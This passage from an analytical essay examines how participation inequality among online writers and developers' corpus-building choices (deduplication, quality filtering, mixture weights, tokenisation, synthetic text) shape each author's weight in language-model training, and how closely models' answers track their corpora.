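Of these studies, Kim and Noh's has the most comments among those that can tell authors apart over many years. They collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users posted on each day's most-read articles on Naver News, South Korea's dominant news site, from January 2008 to September 2020. On average, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the least active half wrote 15%. The top 1% posted between 24 and 31 times the average number in their subject area, which would be about a quarter to a third of all comments.

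These averages probably understate the inequality over the full 13 years. Kim and Noh report that most users posted only one or two comments, but their totals give an average of 42 comments per user. If both figures cover the whole period, the less active half wrote at most about 2.4% of the comments, and the 15% must be an average over shorter periods.

On Twitter, a smaller share of users accounts for half the tweets when the period measured is longer. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, analysed almost all the tweets from March to May 2009. The most prolific users, who together wrote half the tweets in a given period, made up 5.8% of active users over one week, 3.7% over a month and 2.4% over three months. This group grew only from about 232,000 to 294,000 people, while the number of active users tripled. Casual users come and go, so a longer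 period adds many people who tweeted once or twice. Text corpora cover many years, which suggests that they are more concentrated than a sample taken from the same sites over a short period.

The same people also tend to stay at the top. Of the Twitter users in the top group in the first week, 83% were still in it when the period grew to three weeks. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found a similar pattern in posts by Facebook users in New Orleans, where 72% of the first year's top group remained after three years. Prolific writers' extra weight therefore doesn't average out over time.

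Even on Twitter, writing was less concentrated than some descriptions of participation inequality imply. Nielsen writes that user activity follows a Zipf curve, which is a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. In the standard form of this curve, the second most active person writes half as much as the first, the third writes a third as much, and so on. Among 12.2 million writers, about 2,600 would then produce half the text. The actual number on Twitter was more than 100 times as large.

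The best recent figures for Reddit come from *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 189,838 posts and comments by 81,083 authors in five communities between 27 January and 9 February 2026. The Gini coefficient was 0.47, and the top 1% of authors wrote 13.5% of the posts and comments. About 63% of authors contributed only once, and nobody contributed more than 216 times. These figures likely understate long-run inequality because they cover only two weeks.

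Concentration varied between the Reddit communities, from a Gini coefficient of 0.46 for technology to 0.70 for consciousness. On Naver, commenting was most unequal on political news and more even on culture and science. Inequality was higher on popular stories and rose in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye. A model's answers on politics may therefore reflect a narrower group of writers than its answers on lifestyle questions.

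Published top shares set an upper limit on the effective number of authors. The limit is the effective number if everyone in the top group wrote the same amount and everyone outside it wrote the same amount, because any inequality within either group would lower it. For a view that half the authors hold, the last column of the table below gives the smallest shift that would result from a correlation of 0.1 between how much people write and whether they hold the view. The calculation uses the covariance identity and assumes that everyone who holds the view states it at the same rate per post.

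| Text and period | Concentration among active authors | Effective number, as a share of authors | Shift from a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, five communities, two weeks in 2026 (Goyal and colleagues) | Top 1% wrote 13.5% | At most 39% | At least 6 points |
| Naver News comments, 2008–2020 (Kim and Noh) | Top 10% wrote 50%, bottom half 15% | At most 35% | At least 7 points |
| Facebook posts, New Orleans, three years (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper) | Top 7% wrote half | At most 25% | At least 9 points |
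| Amazon film reviews, 1997–2012 (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper) | Top 4% wrote half | At most 15% | At least 12 points |
| Twitter, three months in 2009 (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper) | Top 2.4% wrote half | At most 9% | At least 15 points |

In the invented community, the effective number is 12.3% of the writers, and a correlation of 0.1 would shift the result by 13 points. These figures fall between those for Amazon and Twitter, so the community's concentration is realistic, at least for platforms that researchers observed over months or years.

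The effective number of authors in a whole training corpus is unknown, because nobody has matched authors across all its sources. Combining sites usually raises this number, since each site brings new writers, but the effect on the ratio is less certain. Only 0.5% of the Reddit authors posted in more than one of the five communities, which suggests that most people concentrate on a few subjects. But five communities are a tiny part of Reddit, and Goyal and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the overlap.

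### Posts, edits and words

A developer who trains a model on Wikipedia usually starts from a copy of the articles from a single date, so an edit affects the model only through the text it left in that copy. Someone who inserts 5,000 missing commas, one per edit, adds roughly 5,000 tokens. Someone who writes a 3,000-word article in one edit adds about 4,000. Counting edits gives the first person 5,000 times the weight of the second, whereas counting surviving tokens gives them similar weight. An editor who spends every evening removing vandalism may have made a huge number of edits and added almost no text.

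The headline figures for Wikipedia don't measure how many surviving words each person wrote. Nielsen reports that the 1,000 most active people made about two thirds of the site's edits in 2006. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, using figures from around 2014, report that the top 10,000 editors made a third. Either editing had become much less concentrated or the two counts cover different kinds of edit. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper also cite a finding that 2,005 people created half of the roughly 4.5 million articles in English, an average of over 1,100 each. Creating an article may mean writing a single sentence that other people later expand, so this count doesn't measure surviving words either.

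Counts of comments and reviews are easier to convert into word counts, since other users don't normally rewrite them, but the length of each contribution is missing. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper argue that counting tweets and counting their words should give similar results, because Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters. That argument doesn't work for Amazon reviews or Reddit, where one contribution can be a few words and another several pages.

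Differences in length usually increase the inequality. If author $i$ writes $k_i$ posts with an average length of $\ell_i$, and the number of posts is unrelated to their length, then

$$\frac{N}{N_{\text{eff}}} = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\bar k^2}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_\ell^2}{\bar\ell^2}\right)$$

The first factor comes from the number of posts and the second from their length. If average lengths vary between authors with a standard deviation equal to their mean, the second factor is 2 and the effective number of authors is half the number calculated from post counts alone. For the Reddit sample, the limit would fall from 39% of authors to about 19%. The effective number could instead be higher than the one calculated from post counts if frequent posters write much shorter comments, which would offset some of the extra weight they get from posting often.

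Post counts may be a better guide than word counts to an author's weight on a particular question, because that weight depends on how often the author states a view. Word counts are more informative about an author's influence on everything else in the text, such as vocabulary, tone and the subjects that come up.

A frequent poster's share of all posts can be much larger than their share of new material. In Ramachandran and Chaintreau's data, accounts that posted around 50 links a month were usually passing on links they had already received from someone they followed, while less active users were more likely to post something new to their circle. The main exceptions were 90 accounts with more than 400 links a month, mostly institutions and professional journalists, whose links were almost always original. How much of the repeated material counts in training depends on what developers remove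 from the corpus.

A passage can also influence a model without anyone having read it. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper call content that nobody sees the "digital desert". They estimate that at least 1.1% of the tweets in their data came from people with no followers, and that 31% of the English Wikipedia articles edited in May 2014 had no visitors in the following month. They conclude that such text plays no part in a crowd's collective wisdom, which may be true of a human crowd. The training loss, however, has no term for readership, so an unread page in the corpus counts as much as a popular one of the same length.

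### Whether heavy writers differ from light ones

Under the covariance identity, unequal volume changes the overall result only if how much people write correlates with what they write. Nielsen asserts that the 1% "almost certainly differ" from the 90% who stay silent, but he gives no measurements. For politics, he offers only his impression that most people who post on political blogs are at the extremes.

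Kim and Noh did measure one difference, in hostility. They trained a classifier on labelled Korean text and applied it to a 1% sample of each activity group's comments. "Uncivil" comments contained profanity or personal attacks, while "hateful" ones targeted a social group such as women, old people or the residents of a region.

| Commenters | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
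| Top 10%, without the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

The most active commenters wrote hateful comments at more than twice the rate of the least active. The gap was widest in political news, where participation was also the most unequal. Four other language models showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on one classifier. However, all of them were trained on labels that may be wrong for coded or sarcastic language. Kim and Noh checked the top 1% for near-identical comments that might have come from automated accounts, and concluded there were too few to change the results.

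A rough calculation shows the effect of token weighting. Suppose the most active 10% of commenters write half the comments, an average of 11.6% to 15.2% of their comments are hateful, and everyone else is as hostile as the least active 40%. Between 6.4% and 6.7% of the text would be hateful if every commenter had equal weight, compared with 8.7% to 10.5% when weighting by comments. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because commenters in the middle are likely to be somewhat more hostile than the least active. Before any filtering or post-training, a model fitted to these comments would produce hateful text more often than the average commenter does.

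Hostility doesn't show which side of a dispute a person takes. If the most hostile commenters were split evenly between two parties, the comments would be more hostile than the commenters are as a group, but they wouldn't favour either party. Kim and Noh don't report the political views of the activity groups. Their study also can't show whether hostile people comment more or whether frequent commenting makes people hostile, but the distortion would be the same either way.

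*Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (Berriche 2024), a doctoral thesis on France, deals more directly with political opinion. Berriche identified the Twitter users who had shared at least one item that fact-checkers had classified as fake news. They were a small group, no less educated than other users, but more politicised, more critical of institutions and extremely active. She argues that the amount of news they share can help push their political camp's views onto the public agenda. However, she selected these users for sharing fake news, not for how much they posted, and other very active users, such as journalists and campaigners, may have different political leanings.

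These studies make it plausible that how much people write correlates with their opinions, but they don't measure that correlation for any specific question. This is a serious gap because on Twitter in 2009, a correlation of just 0.1 would have been enough to shift the result by 15 points or more. Surveys rarely help because a typical sample includes very few of the people who write most of the text. If 2.4% of active users write half of the text, a survey of 1,000 active users would reach about 24 of them.

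In a study of almost 8 million Amazon film reviews by 889,176 people, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that quality was not strongly correlated with how much a reviewer wrote. They counted a review as useful if at least one reader had marked it as helpful. By that standard, 64% of the reviews were useful, and 66% of reviewers had written at least one useful review. Prolific reviewers wrote more good reviews mainly because they wrote more reviews. This gives little reason to trust one of their reviews over an occasional reviewer's, which weakens the argument for giving prolific writers extra weight because they write better.

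The most active 4% of reviewers wrote half of all reviews, but just 2.5% wrote half of the useful ones. This may be partly because reviewers who already have many readers can more easily get a single helpful vote. Even so, a developer who keeps only well-rated text could concentrate influence among fewer authors.

Prolific writers also tend to be connected to one another. On Twitter, the users who wrote half the tweets were more likely to follow each other, and they averaged about 1,700 followers, compared with 82 for other active users. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper see these connections as a threat to the independence a wise crowd needs. If the top writers pick up their views from each other, the text contains fewer separate judgements than even the effective number of authors suggests.

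### When software does the writing

People have limited time to write, which limits anyone's share of the text, but software raises that limit enormously. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a copy of Reddit for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that post and comment with little supervision. Goyal and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit over the same two weeks, using communities with the same names on both sites.

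The Moltbook sample contains 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 agents. The top 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of these, and the Gini coefficient was 0.84. One agent wrote 4,219, an average of one every five minutes, day and night. That was almost 6% of the sample and nearly 20 times as many as the busiest person on Reddit wrote. Based on these figures, the effective number of authors is at most about 145, or 3% of the agents.

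Moltbook's posts are public and searchable, so they could end up in future training text. If a developer combined the two samples, the agents would be 6% of the authors but would have written 28% of the posts and comments. Words expressing anger were 77% less common in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts, and words expressing negative emotion in general were 64% less common. In comments, agents used about a third fewer words expressing uncertainty than people did. Including the agents would therefore make the text calmer and more certain, unlike the heaviest human commenters on Naver, who made the text angrier.

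It is also unclear whose views an agent's posts express. A person registers the agent and can give it a persona and interests, but a model trained on other people's writing generates the wording. Goyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that only a minority of the agents are truly autonomous, and their own data can't distinguish these from agents that people direct closely. In either case, the person may write only a short description of the persona, and the agent's schedule then determines how many posts it makes.

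## How building a corpus changes each author's weight

The posts, comments and articles that people publish are not yet training text. A developer has to collect them, remove copies, discard what looks like poor writing and decide how many times the model should go through the rest. Each step multiplies an author's weight by some factor. If author $i$ has published $W_i$ words, the number of tokens the author contributes to training is

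$$n_i = W_i \times c_i \times d_i \times f_i \times r_i \times t_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the share of author $i$'s words that the developer collects. Of those, $d_i$ is the share that survives deduplication (the removal of copies), and $f_i$ is the share of the remainder that passes the quality filters. $r_i$ is the number of passes the model makes over the text, and $t_i$ is the number of tokens per word. Developers don't always work in this order.

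A factor changes the balance of opinion on a question only if it differs between the people who write about that question. If a developer throws away a random half of all comments about traffic, Ana's expected share is still 0.9, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of $w_i(x)$ and cancels. But if her nine comments are on a site that the developer leaves out, Ben's share is 1.

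### Collecting text

Most of the raw material comes from Common Crawl. Xie and Avila (2024) report in *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* that it supplied around 60% of GPT-3's training data, and that English is the main language of an estimated 46% of Common Crawl's documents. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Hindi has the third most speakers, but ranks fourth in newspapers and magazines and outside the top twelve in books. Many Hindi speakers cannot read or write, and much of India's educated elite writes in English.

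Readers sometimes decide what a developer collects. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined an open replica of that collection and found that 1% of its 311,000 sites supplied 75% of the documents. Most of the content was mainstream news. Reddit users gave weight to reporters by linking to their articles, although the users wrote none of the text.

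*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a more recent corpus, built for an open model from the research institute Ai2. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases and used simple rules to remove 84.6% of them. The rules drop spam, adult sites, very short or very long documents, and everything that isn't in English, so people who write only in other languages get a factor of zero. For academic papers, the developers ran their own crawler, which obeyed site owners' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls.

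A developer can also pay for access. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained partly on 193 million licensed articles from 916 newspaper and trade-press archives. A licence like this can give journalists weight for articles that a crawler would never have reached.

### Removing copies

Olmo 3's developers removed copies from the web text in three steps. Deleting exact copies reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced those to 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 80 English words), keeping at least one occurrence of each. This cut the remaining text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the original 38.7 billion.

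Deduplication reduces a press release reposted on a thousand sites to one copy. Someone who has written a thousand different comments keeps all of them, and their share of the corpus rises because other people's duplicates are gone. Deduplication reduces the weight of press offices and syndicated columnists, but it doesn't reduce participation inequality among people who write their own text. It can also miss short slogans. If Ana pasted one sentence under nine different articles, all nine copies could stay, because each page would still be a different document and the sentence would be too short for the last step to remove.

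Whether copies should count depends on whether reposting is a kind of endorsement. If it is, deleting copies removes votes. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, treats the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality and restores part of their weight. Its developers kept one copy of each web document, then repeated it 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times for 6 to 100, 8 times for 101 to 1,000 and 10 times for more than 1,000. The press release would count 8 times. Web documents with more than one copy make up 37% of the final training text, and those with only one make up 20%.

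An author's weight also depends on how widely a corpus's builders search for copies. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the makers of FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, removed near-copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot. A page that stayed online through ten snapshots could appear ten times, so people whose pages stay up for years get extra weight.

### Quality filters

Many developers train a small classifier to score how closely each document resembles text they regard as good, then keep the high-scoring ones. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Its examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its examples of ordinary text were random pages from Common Crawl. They used the rebuilt filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census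 data by postcode.

Articles from richer, more educated and more urban places received higher scores. In a regression on 968 schools, a doubling of local home values corresponded to an average score one percentage point higher, as did an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. A school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The number of articles an 11-point difference would remove depends on where the developer sets the cutoff.

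Subject and style had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. That penalty is a problem if the corpus is meant to represent opinions, because people often state them in the first person. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it did not select for accuracy.

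Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents labelled as African American Language. By the paper's counts, an older filter, the list of banned words used for the web corpus C4, removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents.

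Unreliable labels weaken this evidence. Deas and colleagues tested the filters on documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language with a probability of at least 0.8. When three native speakers checked such documents in C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a good filter should remove. Two of the three filters that did not disadvantage the African American Language group used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so that choice alone does not explain the pattern.

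Current filters are often trained on different examples of good writing. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes one from the DataComp-LM project, whose positive examples are machine-written instructions with responses and the top-scoring answers from the Reddit community "Explain Like I'm Five". Olmo 3's filter adds two collections of chatbot conversations. These filters tend to keep a larger share of the text from people who write clear answers to questions than from people who argue in fragments.

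FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, relies even more on a model's judgement. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the classifier used to filter it was trained on ratings of educational value by Llama 3, a language model. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the 15 trillion that *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) gives for FineWeb. *SmolLM2* found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style tests, while one trained on the DataComp-LM text did better on everyday common sense, so its developers combined the two in a ratio of 60 to 40.

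These filters keep or remove whole documents, and a forum page may have fifty authors. A careless comment on a thoughtful thread can stay in the corpus because of what the other 49 people wrote.

### How many times the model reads a source

After filtering, developers set the mixture weights, which are the shares of training tokens that each source gets. Dividing the number of training tokens drawn from a source by the source's size in tokens gives the average number of passes over it. The figures in *Olmo 3* give the following numbers for pretraining.

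| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
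| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

An author of mathematics pages gets about eight times the weight per token of the average web author. Wikipedia's editors get only slightly more than the average web author, despite the site's reputation for exemplary text.

To choose the mixture, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the answers to test questions, and fitted a formula relating the mixture to the results. They then picked the mixture with the best predicted result, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Their tests concentrated on science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the chosen mixture greatly increased the share of web text on science and software. An author's weight therefore depends partly on whether text like theirs improves scores on those tests.

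Increasing the share of science in a corpus doesn't change which side of an argument about traffic has more weight, because everyone who writes about traffic has their weight multiplied by the same factor. Selecting text by quality within a subject can change it. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, ranked each topic's pages by quality score, and repeated the best ones. In one example, they leave out the bottom 40% of the text and include the top 5% seven times. Two people who disagree could therefore get factors of 0 and 7 because one writes more like a textbook.

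A larger example combines filtering with repeated passes. Suppose two invented authors, Cara and Dev, have each published 100,000 words. They discuss the same questions equally often and disagree on all of them. Cara writes for a source that the model reads three times, and all her text survives. Dev's text is in a web crawl that the model reads once, after a filter has removed 90% of his words. At 1.3 tokens per word, Cara contributes

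$$100{,}000 \times 3 \times 1.3 = 390{,}000$$

tokens and Dev contributes

$$100{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 1.3 = 13{,}000.$$

Cara has 30 times Dev's weight, so the pooled distribution gives her answer a probability of 30/31, or about 97%. Neither factor is extreme, since Olmo 3 made three passes over GitHub code, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web text for its predecessor, OLMo 2, was the top 10% by quality score. The ratio between frequent and one-time posters on Usenet is also roughly 30, so a developer's choices can create as large a gap between two equally active writers.

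But the 10% is an average for the whole source. If Dev writes in a consistent style, the filter may keep nearly everything he wrote or almost nothing. Filtering can therefore give authors unequal weights even when everyone in the source wrote the same amount.

Soofi S, which finished training in May 2026, has one of the most recent fully documented recipes. Its developers used English web text that others had already sorted by quality. They trained on the high-quality and machine-written portions two to six times and left out the medium-quality portion. They also saved the most selective mixture for the last quarter of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was falling. Droste and colleagues argue that the model learns from text most effectively at that stage. If they are right, a token's influence also depends on when it appears in training, so the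 product above is incomplete.

### Languages and tokens per word

English has so much more text than most languages that a model trained on everything would see very little of the others. A common remedy is to sample each language in proportion to its size raised to a power below one. If language $\ell$ has $S_\ell$ tokens, its share of training is

$$\frac{S_\ell^{\alpha}}{\sum_k S_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

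Suppose one language has 100 times as much text as another. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the larger language gets only 10 times the share, so training samples each text in the smaller language 10 times as often as each text in the larger one. At $\alpha = 1$, the languages keep their original proportions, and at $\alpha = 0$ they all get equal shares. Changing $\alpha$ moves weight between languages but leaves the authors within each language as unequal as before.

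Droste and colleagues set the share of German directly. German made up 7.2% of the text prepared for the first phase and 15.3% for the second, or about 9% of training overall. The recipe they started from gave 5% to all languages other than English combined. Good German text was scarce, so the developers trained the model on one set of web pages 8.4 times and added text machine-translated from English into German. Increasing the share of German therefore gave some English-language authors additional weight, through translations that counted as German.

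Giving German a larger share of the corpus affects answers in English only if the model carries information from one language to the other. Xie and Avila asked ChatGPT the same questions in several languages in December 2023. Its answers about politically sensitive subjects differed greatly between English and Chinese, but its answers in Burmese were close to the English ones. They suspect that the Burmese answers relied on English text. The test was small and informal, but the result fits the idea that a model relies more on text from neighbouring contexts when it has little text for the current one.

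The last factor, tokens per word, depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenisers usually give common strings their own token and break rare ones into pieces. A sentence that takes 10 tokens in English might take 30 in a language that the tokeniser's designers had little text for. If a developer trains on all available text, authors in that language contribute three times as many terms to the loss for the same content. If the developer instead gives each language a fixed share of tokens, only a third as many of those authors' sentences fit.

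A "yes" that takes three tokens still counts as one answer to a question, because the first token mostly determines the answer and the other two are then nearly certain.

### Models as authors

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written. One way to count authors in such a corpus is to treat each model as a single author. If one author has a share $s$ of the text, the effective number of authors cannot exceed $1/s^2$. A model that wrote 20% of a corpus would therefore limit the effective number to 25, even if millions of people had written the rest.

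Olmo 3's pretraining text was mostly human writing, but the developers then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens in a stage they call midtraining. Sources they label as synthetic supplied 57.5% of those tokens. The synthetic text includes 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote from Reddit posts and comments. GPT-4o mini's share alone limits the effective number of authors in midtraining to at most about 290. But the labelled synthetic text is only about 1% of pretraining and midtraining combined.

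Counting GPT-4o mini as one author makes sense for wording and format, since its habits will appear in all the questions, but less sense for content, because the facts came from many Reddit users. For those users, the rewriting is like another training pass over their posts in different words. *It's All Training* (2026) takes the practice to its limit with a fully synthetic training recipe. Under such a recipe, human authors influence the trained model only through the models that generate the text and any human writing those models start from.

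Web pages written with a model's help are harder to count because they carry no label and detectors give only estimates. Filters that use chatbot writing as an example of quality may also keep these pages more often than ordinary human ones, which would further raise the models' share.

Machine-written text may also give extra weight to earlier authors. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) reports on a study of self-published Amazon bestsellers by Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University. The group measured how much of each book consisted of phrases that occur in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. The share was 41.6% in books with substantial detected AI writing, 37.2% in books with none, and 19.1% in prize-winning or nominated literature, which makes the gap between the first two look small. The overlap also does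 not prove where a phrase came from. But if models do reuse rare phrases, the writers who coined them gain weight each time AI-written text that repeats them enters a corpus.

### What outsiders can check

Few developers publish enough to work out these factors. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Disclosure of the training data's size met the standard for 37 releases, but disclosure of its breakdown by subject or source domain did so for only three, and by language for two. The audit covered only releases with publicly available model weights.

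Developers don't reliably disclose more about training data in later releases. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the data sources and the share of training each received. Its reports on later Llama models gave broader descriptions or percentages for general categories.

Fully open projects allow much closer checks. For Soofi S, Droste and colleagues list the size, number of passes and final share of every source. Outsiders can rebuild about 99% of its mixture, and the rest is licensed newspapers. For Olmo models, Ai2 provides a search engine, infini-gram, that counts how often any phrase appears in a large body of text, and a tool that links a model's output to matching training text. A blogger could search for some of their distinctive sentences, see whether they were kept, and estimate their weight from the number of passes.

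The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Even a complete list of web domains with token counts would not show how unevenly the text is divided among authors. All 81,083 authors in the Reddit sample would appear under a single domain name. A domain's share would match an author's share only for a site with one author, such as a personal blog.

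## Whether trained models follow the amount of text

In the ideal pooling result, a model's probability for a view equals that view's share of the relevant text. Outsiders can test this on fully open projects by counting what the corpus contains and then questioning the model trained on it. Researchers can also train small models on text in which they control how often each answer appears.

A strict test has to compare amounts as well as directions. Suppose a corpus contains $n_A$ statements of answer A and $n_B$ statements of answer B. A simple way to describe how a model responds is

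$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = b\left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Proportionality means $b$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the model gives the majority more than its share of the probability, and if it is below 1, the model moves towards an even split. The constant $b$ is the advantage A has when both sides write the same amount, perhaps because A is correct or because its supporters write more polished prose. In the town, where the comments favour "yes" by nine to one, a model with $b = 1$ would give "yes" a probability of 90% if $\gamma$ were 1, 98.8% if it were 2 and 75% if it were 0.5.

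### Comparing models with their corpora

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight models with five corpora and with the American public, using 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and voting rights. In an existing survey, at least 1,500 people had said whether they agreed with each decision.

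Xu and colleagues scored a model by asking it about each case in six wordings, sampling five answers to each, and taking the share that supported the court's decision. They scored a corpus by searching it for keywords, having Llama-3-70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5, and converting the average rating into a probability. For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, the open corpus used to train Ai2's OLMo models.

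Only the two OLMo models had their exact training corpus, Dolma, among the five corpora. Their scores correlated with Dolma's at 0.63 and 0.57, significantly more strongly than with the human groups' scores. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two older models did not fit the pattern. BLOOMZ, which is multilingual, did not correlate significantly with the corpora, and T0 correlated significantly only with the surveyed public.

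The correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases, and with only 32 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.80. All the models except BLOOMZ and T0 also correlated with Dolma, although it was the documented training corpus of only two of them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models resemble web text in general than that each model resembles its own corpus. Llama-3-70B was both a rater and one of the models tested, so how it rates text could affect both sides of its own comparison. People's ratings of 80 of the documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Llama-3-70B's.

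The corpus scores give every document the same weight, so they cannot distinguish token weighting from equal author weighting. Suppose one columnist publishes 50 articles in favour of a ruling, and 50 bloggers publish one post each against it. Averaging over documents gives 50% in favour. Equal author weighting would give 1 in 51, or 2%. If each article has three times as much text about the ruling as each post, token weighting would give 75%.

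A correlation also ignores scale. If a corpus supported rulings at rates between 10% and 90%, and a model supported the same rulings at rates between 45% and 55%, the two could still correlate perfectly. In the formula above, $\gamma$ would then be about 0.1, which is far from proportional.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used a broader set of questions and found a higher correlation, 0.87. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice applications to OLMo 2, Falcon 2 and Pythia models, using 72 versions of each statement and sampling 30 answers to each version. They grouped the results into eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment. A language model judged whether documents sampled from the corpora supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's score was the number of supporting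 documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum.

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy area, so a correlation of 0.87 for a single model and corpus would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.97 or above in the comparisons that Ceron and colleagues describe, so almost any corpus would predict almost any model. The base models leaned only weakly in either direction because their answers often changed with the wording. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation does not establish causality.

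The base models supported an open foreign policy, while their pretraining documents opposed it. Ceron and colleagues found that the statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as the Middle East, Guantanamo and American trade. One would expect this disagreement if a text's weight depends on context, because text about Guantanamo should have little effect on an answer about the European Union, even if a researcher files both under foreign policy.

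Ceron and colleagues also report that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every data set they examined, but their classifier's errors may account for much of the gap. The classifier labelled 12,790 documents in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus as left-leaning and 4,644 as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.8 to one. On a test set of news articles, it wrongly labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to one. More than nine in ten documents in the corpus are neutral, so even a low rate of such errors could affect the totals. A separate count by news outlet, adjusted for the many left-leaning outlets on the list, put the left's share at 59%, or about 1.5 to one.

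### How often a name appears

Researchers can count mentions of a name more reliably than expressions of a view. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data for two OLMo models. They then gave each model pairs of these names, asked which was more popular, and used its answers to rank them. The ranking's correlation with the number of mentions was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

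These correlations are high partly because of how Mozafari and colleagues chose the names. In each category, they took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned names from a larger sample. A ranking that only separated the famous half from the obscure half would already have a correlation of 0.87. Correlations within each half are more informative. For the larger model, they were 0.51 among the famous names and 0.31 among the obscure ones.

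Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. Their results show how judgements and page views each correlate with mentions, but not how they correlate with each other, which the conclusion requires. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with a different quantity, the probability that a model gives to a name, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 across 22 models. Page views and mentions correlate at 0.76 in the data of Mozafari and colleagues, so it is hard to tell which of them a model is following.

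Popularity is also an unusually favourable subject for a test of frequency, because the number of times people mention something is good evidence of its fame. Mentions are much less useful for measuring approval, since a thousand complaints about an airline raise its count as much as a thousand compliments.

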